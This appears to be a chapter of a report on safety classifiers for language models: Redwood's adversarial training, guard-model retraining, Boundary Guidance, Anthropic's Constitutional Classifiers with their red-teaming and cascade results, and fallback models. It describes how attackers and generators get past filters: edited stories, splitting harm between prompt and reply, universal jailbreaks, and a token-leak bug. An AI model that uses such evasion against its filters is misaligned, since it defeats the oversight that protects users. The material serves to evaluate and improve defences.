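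To count, an injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. If the story had already mentioned the injury, the new sentence counted only if it made the injury worse than a reader would expect. The stories came from a large archive of fan fiction. A model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the continuations, and an encoder with 304 million parameters classified them.

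The initial training set had 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them with injuries. Injuries are rare in the archive, so the researchers had used rules of thumb to find more. One rule looked for "sliced" near a word for a weapon, with no words for food nearby. Three rounds of adversarial training followed:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand, which added 1,492 to the training set.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
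- Contractors used a tool that helped them edit stories to find errors faster, which added 4,904 more.

Each round removed the same number of initial examples as it added, so all four classifiers had equally large training sets.

The researchers then chose very strict thresholds. They had people compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, and used the lowest threshold at which the filtered ones were still about as good. With this threshold, the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury. The final test set contained 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 involved injuries.

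| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless texts rejected | Preference for filtered text (50% = equal quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Handwritten examples added | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Tool-assisted examples added | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

All four classifiers missed about one injury in a thousand, including the one with no adversarial training. The low error rate is therefore due to the strict threshold. Each classifier missed only two or three injuries, so the test could have detected only a very large improvement, and two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%.

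Rejecting a quarter of harmless texts did little harm because the generator could try again, up to 100 times, and another harmless sentence was usually just as good. An operator who filters replies could also generate another reply, though this would take more compute. Filtering prompts doesn't allow this, because a person with a harmless question needs that particular question answered, and a false positive rate of 25% would make the service unusable.

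Adversarial training did make errors harder to find. In these tests the contractors had to get an injury past the strict threshold.

| Average time to find an error | Initial classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The figures without the tool come from a small experiment, and the 95% interval for the 44 minutes runs from 31 to 67.

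Even 26 minutes is much less than the average error rate would suggest. Redwood estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences that got past the initial classifier contained an injury. Finding one by random sampling would have meant labelling around 30,000 sentences, for about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Most of this difference comes from searching deliberately and little from the tool, since contractors without it needed only 20 minutes.

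### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood later said that its first announcement of these results had been too positive, and that it regretted misleading people about how much the project had achieved. The project aimed to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as its developers could tell, and it fell well short. Adversarial training didn't lower the failure rate on random stories or eliminate blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a sentence in which a man plainly dies a gruesome death but which the classifier gave only a 0.10% probability of injury.

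The search times remain valid, but Redwood became more doubtful about what they mean. It suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise texts that contractors had edited and flagging them more readily. In a follow-up test with the threshold at 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples harmless, although about two-thirds of them contained injuries. It had barely learned to identify the injuries in these texts, even after training on thousands of similar ones.

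A source shortcut could explain both results. Injuries appeared in 10% of the initial training examples but 62% of the tool-assisted ones, so a classifier that recognised the tool's texts could multiply its estimated odds of an injury by about 15. That would raise a score of 0.1% to about 1.5%, which is enough to block a text at a threshold of 0.2% but far too low at 50%. The classifier would then catch more edited texts without getting better at recognising injuries, and its results on ordinary stories would stay the same, as they did. Fomin found the same problem in collections of prompt attacks, where the source of a text helps to predict its label.

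Redwood thought other choices might have worked better, so it did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse a simple trick many times. With frequent retraining, the trick would have stopped working and contractors would have had to look for new ones. The instructions also told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, which encouraged borderline cases. Redwood thought that it should have rewarded them for finding blatant failures, and that a larger model would have learned more from so few examples.

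### A corrected region or a better concept

Adversarial training may correct a classifier's boundary only around the kinds of text that the searchers found, or it may teach the classifier the intended concept, such as injury, and so make errors rarer on all kinds of text.

Some of the evidence from Ziegler and colleagues suggests that the benefits of training extended beyond texts similar to the training examples. Training on handwritten and paraphrased examples also made errors harder to find with the tool. The final classifier caught most of the texts that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Most of the texts that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so training hadn't created many new weak spots.

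The remaining errors also seemed less serious. The worst error sampled from the initial classifier explicitly mentioned that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. If a classifier has learned what an injury is, its remaining errors should be the indirect cases that people also find hard. Labellers did disagree more often about adversarial examples (10.2%) than about ordinary stories (0.4%).

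But the milder errors are weak evidence about the boundary as a whole. One researcher rated ten examples per classifier, and the contractors' instructions had steered them towards borderline injuries. Members of the research team, who searched differently, found direct injuries that got past the adversarially trained classifiers. The contractors may therefore have found milder errors more because of where they searched than because the classifier's remaining errors were mild.

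The effect of each training round is clearer in a recent filter. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. The security company Sangfor, where some of them work, retrains it whenever its staff confirm a new kind of error. Language models write about 4,000 examples for each round, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives the guard model's F1 on five kinds of text, each of which had its own round of training.

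| Kind of text | Original filter | Just before its own round | Just after its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| One form of disguised request | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Another form of disguised request | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other kinds of text raised these scores by 3 to 11 points, and the round aimed at each kind raised them by another 11 to 74. This isn't surprising for the new topics, since whether to block misinformation about territory, for example, is the operator's choice, and training on other topics doesn't cover it. The disguised requests are better evidence that training on one kind of text carries over poorly to another, because the filter's earlier training had already covered the harms in them. After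 five rounds of training on other problems, its F1 on the last form of disguised request was still only 68.7.

The filter did generalise within each form. The final version had F1 scores between 92 and 97 on separate sets of disguised requests, which Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research and did not use in training. The corrected regions evidently extended well beyond the training examples but covered much less than the whole concept of harm.

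The harmless half of the data strongly affects where the boundary ends up. For a new topic, all the harmless examples are about the same topic as the harmful ones, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the topic. The developers keep every example that the deployed filter gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. For gambling, the resulting filter caught 98.9% of the harmful texts with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.5%. When they trained it without the easy examples, it caught 89.9% with an FPR of 8.8%. Most of the deployed filter's errors on gambling were harmful texts it had missed, so training on the errors alone pushed the boundary too far the other way.

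Language models can now search for a filter's failures too. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train one as an adversary, but its outputs varied too little and were often harmless texts that a classifier wrongly rejected. In *RvB* (2026), a guard went from stopping none of an automated adversary's attacks to stopping 45% over four rounds, and for most tasks a successful attack took more attempts than before. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that training against an adversary that keeps developing reduced the success rate of attack types left out of training from 54% to 26%. Training against a fixed collection of attacks reduced it only to 49%.

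Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. A good result against a fixed set of adversarial texts therefore shows only that the filter stops those texts and others like them. Measuring how much effort attackers need to get past the filter is more informative, provided that they know how it works and have time to learn from their failures. Developers make this kind of measurement when they pay people to attack a filter before release, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers.

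### Pressure without malice

A language model can push against a filter even when nobody means it to. Redwood's generator tried again whenever the classifier rejected a sentence, so it kept going until something passed. If a share p of its sentences contain an injury, the share of injuries among the accepted ones is

p·FNR / [p·FNR + (1 − p)·(1 − FPR)]

The initial classifier had a false negative rate of 0.08% and a false positive rate of 25.5%. In the test set, where 2.4% of sentences contain an injury, about 0.003% of the sentences it accepts contain one. For a story in which 90% of continuations would injure someone, that share rises to about 1%, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The filter still rejects nearly all the injuries, but there are few harmless continuations to accept, so the injuries it misses make up a larger share of what gets through.

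Fine-tuning can train the generator itself to push against the filter. If developers reward a model whenever its reply passes the filter, a reply just below the threshold gets the same reward as one far below it, so the reward doesn't push replies any further once they pass. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model to avoid the filter often pushes its replies towards the decision boundary, where the filter produces more false positives and false negatives.

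Their argument starts from the value of a reply. Let t be the probability that the reply is unsafe, as estimated by the filter, and u the benefit to the user of seeing it. Showing an unsafe reply costs 1, and blocking a safe one costs λ. The expected value is

u − t, if t is below the threshold and the user sees the reply

−λ(1 − t), if t is at or above the threshold and the filter blocks it

With u = 1, λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the values are as follows.

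| Probability that the reply is unsafe | Outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Shown | +0.95 |
| 0.45 | Shown | +0.55 |
| 0.55 | Blocked | −0.45 |
| 0.95 | Blocked | −0.05 |

If u is the same for all replies, the value falls as t rises towards the threshold, drops at the threshold, where the filter starts blocking, and then rises again as wrong blocks become less likely. The system as a whole therefore does worst on replies just above the threshold.

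The remedy, which Ball and Haupt call Boundary Guidance, is to fine-tune the generator with the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|

A separate model estimates u, and the second term rewards replies that the filter can confidently classify as either safe or unsafe. They trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 ordinary, harmful and adversarial prompts, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the filtered replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3.

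| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness changed little, and only the gains for the 0.5B model and Gemma were statistically significant. Without the estimate of u, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest refused almost everything and its helpfulness fell to 1.40.

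These results are better evidence that the proposed training helps than that models trained to avoid the filter drift towards its boundary. Ball and Haupt did not measure that drift, because they compared their models only with the same models before fine-tuning. Whether it happens should depend on the reward. A pass-or-fail reward stops increasing once an output passes the filter, but a reward of −t, which they also discuss, keeps increasing as the score falls to zero. Training a second set of models with each of these rewards would show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the boundary and how much from any training that uses the filter's scores.

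The reward also relies on the filter being right when it is confident. The safety term treats a reply scored 0.95 the same as one scored 0.05, on the assumption that the filter will block the first. If the filter confidently accepts some kind of harmful reply, training may lead the generator to produce more of that kind, and so to find adversarial inputs that no one was looking for. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk. It could well arise in practice, because guard models are often overconfident.

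One of their variations on this training made three of the four models more harmful and all four less helpful. It rewarded replies to unsafe prompts for being more clearly unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of replies that the filter blocked rose from 33 to 305, but enough harmful ones still got through to raise the model's harmfulness from 0.14 to 0.27.

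The measured gains in helpfulness also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models trained without u, harmfulness again fell for all four, but helpfulness rose only for the largest. Each result comes from a single training run. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens if the operator later replaces the filter. A generator that has learned to get confident scores from the old filter may get quite different scores from its replacement.

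## Deployed filters: red-teaming and production traffic

Developers who run a filter in a commercial service can pay people to attack it (red-teaming) and record how often it blocks real traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results of both kinds for its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

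### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed topics written in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and common medicines.

A language model without safety training writes requests on all these topics, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Programs then translate the texts, paraphrase them and combine them with known types of jailbreak, so that the same content appears in many forms. The researchers add harmless texts from contractors and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection. To forbid or allow something else later, they can change the list and generate new data.

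Adding texts generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%. The list contains topics that share words with the forbidden ones, such as purifying natural gas, which serve as hard negatives. It also contains crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. The filter should let those through because it is meant to detect only chemical weapons, and including them keeps it from learning to flag anything criminal. Leaving out any one group of allowed topics made the classifiers worse.

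For the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues left out the "harmless" requests from their automated red-teaming, because these hard negatives resembled forbidden topics so closely that they mostly added noise to the labels.

### What the 2025 tests measured

The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the reply and updates its score at every token, so it can stop a reply before it is complete.

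For the red-teaming, the researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 per report. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

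The filter that human red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use. The better-known figure, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate, comes from a later version that used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. That rise was measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them. The later version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers, but no one spent thousands of hours attacking this version. The 2025 results therefore show that a very strict filter can withstand human attackers and that a usable one can withstand automated tests, but not that a usable filter can withstand human attackers.

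The red-teaming results also depend on how the researchers graded the answers. Many of the best reports succeeded with long or watered-down answers that scored well but weren't very useful to an attacker. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty but doesn't explain how this fits with the paper's count of zero.

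The average refusal rate also hides large differences between topics. On chemistry questions from real users, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so some of the errors seem to occur because small models can't process advanced chemistry accurately.

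### Judging the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that further attacks revealed. Attackers could make the prompt and the reply each look harmless alone, even though the full exchange contained dangerous information. These attacks also made the protected model less capable. Its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The researchers took this difference between attacks as a warning that someone could find one that reduces the model's capability even less.

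The exchange classifier, which replaced the prompt classifier, reads the prompt and then keeps checking the reply alongside it as the model writes. To see why the prompt helps, suppose that one in 1,000 replies with a certain wording answers a harmful prompt. A classifier that sees only the reply can at best give all of them a score of 0.1%, which is too low for any practical threshold to block. If it also sees the prompt, it can give the one harmful exchange a high score and the other 999 low scores.

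The researchers didn't need to train a separate exchange classifier, because their existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, since a larger model had to process the replies. Including the prompt can also skew a classifier's output, as it did when Llama Guard 3 classified blank replies by their prompts. That matters less for a filter meant to classify the exchange as a whole.

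### A probe for replies that are still being written

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues trained an activation probe. At token t it takes the protected model's activations from all layers, ψₜ, and computes a score zₜ = w·ψₜ + b. It then averages the scores of the last M tokens to smooth out isolated errors, as Kramár and colleagues' rolling means do:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ zₜ₋ₖ, for k from 0 to M − 1

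Averaging over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. For example, two exchanges might both open with the same question about household cleaners, and only one later turn to chemical weapons. With the ordinary loss, the shared opening counts once as harmful and once as harmless, so training pushes its score towards 50%. The probe would then give harmless questions about cleaning products too high a score.

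The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is high. The loss for an exchange with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is

L = Σ wₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where CE is the cross-entropy, the second sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. They use τ = 1. Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +3.

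| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, because the probe did flag the harmful part. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score adds a lot to the loss, which makes sense because one flag is enough to stop a reply. When all three scores are −3 in a harmful exchange, the weights are equal and the loss is 3.05, so the probe still learns from exchanges it misses completely.

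Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small language model trained for the same task and almost as well as one three times that size, while using a tiny fraction of the compute. Leaving out the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse.

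However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The paper doesn't report how many more. Two filters can evidently refuse the same share of general conversation but different shares of harmless scientific requests, so a developer who sets the threshold on general conversation also needs to test the filter on those requests.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. The two ranked the attacks less similarly than two separate language models trained for the task did. Adding a second filter trained on similar data therefore improved protection here, probably because the probe reads activations instead of text. The test may make the probe look slightly better than it is, because the people who wrote these attacks were presumably trying to get past classifiers that read text and had no reason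 to look for the probe's weaknesses.

### The cascade

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and if the score is above a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score is

0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the final threshold is 0 and the probe gives a score of +3, which contributes 1.65 to the total. If the classifier gives −2, the total is +0.75 and the system blocks the exchange. If it gives −5, the total is −0.6 and the exchange goes through. The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is fairly negative.

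In a month of traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on passed the second check. A first stage that uses little compute can therefore raise many false alarms, because the classifier clears them, but the classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe confidently scores as safe, because it never receives them.

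### How much safer is the final system?

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals in this table are exact 95% Poisson, calculated from the counts.

| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Cost relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
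|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but its interval includes the first system's rate. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one.

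The evidence for exchange classification is somewhat better. The three systems that use it together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the system that doesn't. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in their favour would occur about 4% of the time. The counts are far too small to determine which of the three is safest.

These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, but one person may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, so the true uncertainty is larger. The tests also changed. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Testers no longer needed credits to send queries, which could have lowered the measured rate just by encouraging them to send more. They also received sample questions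 with the grading criteria, which should have improved their attacks. The protected models differed too.

The choice of testers matters at least as much. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got the cascade of two language models to answer every question in enough detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

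The cost saving is much clearer than the safety gain. The final system costs about a thirtieth as much as the separate prompt and reply classifiers, and Anthropic estimates it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses about 140 more queries per million than the cascade of two language models. These figures come from different periods and different models' traffic, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with the filters.

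### What production traffic can't show

A refusal rate combines correct and incorrect blocks. If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

refusal rate = p · (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR

Very different filters can have the same refusal rate. All three in this invented example refuse 0.05% of a million exchanges.

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful and blocked | Harmful and missed | Harmless and blocked |
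|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 410 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 100 |

An operator who knows only the refusal rate can conclude that the FPR is at most about 0.05%, which limits how many harmless users the filter blocks on average. The operator cannot infer the FNR from the refusal rate. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The two are the same only if almost all the blocked queries were harmless.

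Misses are hard to count because nothing marks them in the logs. If one allowed exchange in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold, but they would then overlook the harmful ones that the filter confidently scored as safe. Red-teaming can find those, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in real traffic.

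The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. The figure therefore doesn't account for how people respond to a block, such as by rewording the question and trying again.

### OpenAI's topic filter and fallback model

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite its GPT-5 system card. A fast classifier detects only whether a text is about biology, and a second one that needs more compute checks the biology texts for harm. Topic would be a poor shortcut for judging harm, since most biology is harmless, but here it only determines which texts reach the second stage. Topic is also easier to recognise than intent, so the first classifier can be small. However, a harmful request that doesn't look like biology never reaches the second stage.

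When a request is flagged for cybersecurity reasons, OpenAI may answer it with a weaker model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the fallback and says the company expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. It also acknowledges that automated systems can mistake legitimate security work for an attack. In a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) points to dozens of complaints from programmers about such mistakes. We can't work out the error rate from complaints, because we don't know how many were justified or how many other people were affected but didn't complain.

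Vaughan also reports that repeated flags can cause OpenAI to send all of a user's requests to the weaker model. This is hardest on people who test security software for a living, because they send similar requests all day and a filter that misclassifies one will probably misclassify many.

OpenAI addresses this by vetting users and refusing fewer requests from defenders who pass. Vetting gives the system information that a classifier cannot get from the text, since an attacker and a defender may send exactly the same words. Suppose a request from the general public has a 20% chance of being harmful, and vetted users are 100 times less likely to mean harm. The chance for a vetted user's request is then 0.2%. As in the earlier Gaussian formula, this difference should shift the boundary without rotating it.

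### A deliberately broad filter

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters than before, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also reported that participants in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

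The 5% isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and counts as flagged if any one of them is. If each session had ten requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would contain a flag.

A fallback model should also lower the blocking threshold. If a wrong block causes a loss of c and a missed harmful request causes a loss of m, an operator should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds c / (c + m). With c = 1 and m = 99, the threshold is 1%. If a decent answer from an older model reduces c to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A well-run filter with a fallback should therefore produce more false positives than one that refuses outright.

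In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI describes triggering the fallback by asking "What is protein?", though the question worked again soon afterwards. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

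A tester who publishes as seconds0 sent 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test is small and self-published, and the gap between biology and virology could be chance, but the gap between those two subjects and the unrelated ones is too large to be chance.

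seconds0 calls the result a misfire, but the filter was mostly doing what its developers intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that it could release the model sooner. It still counts the harmless ones as false positives. More training on the same rules wouldn't have removed them, because the rules themselves were too broad.

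Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote those rules to describe the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own tests, these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The filter still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. It also still blocks professional research that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

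Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling harmless biology requests from ambiguous ones. That may well be true, but a drop in fallbacks can't establish it, because raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks but cause more misses. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests, but gives no miss rate. It could separate the two explanations by reporting the recall of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, with their thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate.

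A later figure has the same problem. Anthropic reports 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives with Fable 5.1, but says this is partly because it now allows users to look for software vulnerabilities with it.

### Hidden blocks, complaints and appeals

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card disclosed a silent downgrade for some requests about advanced AI development. Researchers objected, and Anthropic made the fallback visible within days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It also said that choosing an invisible safeguard had been a mistake.

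Operators face a trade-off in deciding whether to show users that a filter has blocked them. An attacker learns from every visible block that the last attempt failed, but people can't complain about a block they don't know about, so hiding blocks removes one of the few ways an operator learns of false positives. If a hidden filter draws no complaints, its false positive rate may be low, or users may not know they were blocked.

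Even a visible block can be hard for a user to understand. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The blocked text also stays in the conversation and can trigger them again. One harmless document could therefore produce several false positives, and the error rate per request would then differ from the rate per user.

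The help page also says that Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests to discourage coordinated attacks, but not for blocked cybersecurity requests, because its false positive rates are lower for biology. The charge makes searching for the filter's errors more expensive, but people with harmless questions occasionally pay it too.

The available appeal figures cover banned accounts, not blocked requests. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is 11% of appeals, up from about 3% in the previous six months, when it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because people who think a ban was a mistake are more likely to appeal, which raises the share of reversals, while many others with a good case probably never appeal. People are even less likely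 to contest a single blocked question, since most will just read the older model's answer and carry on.
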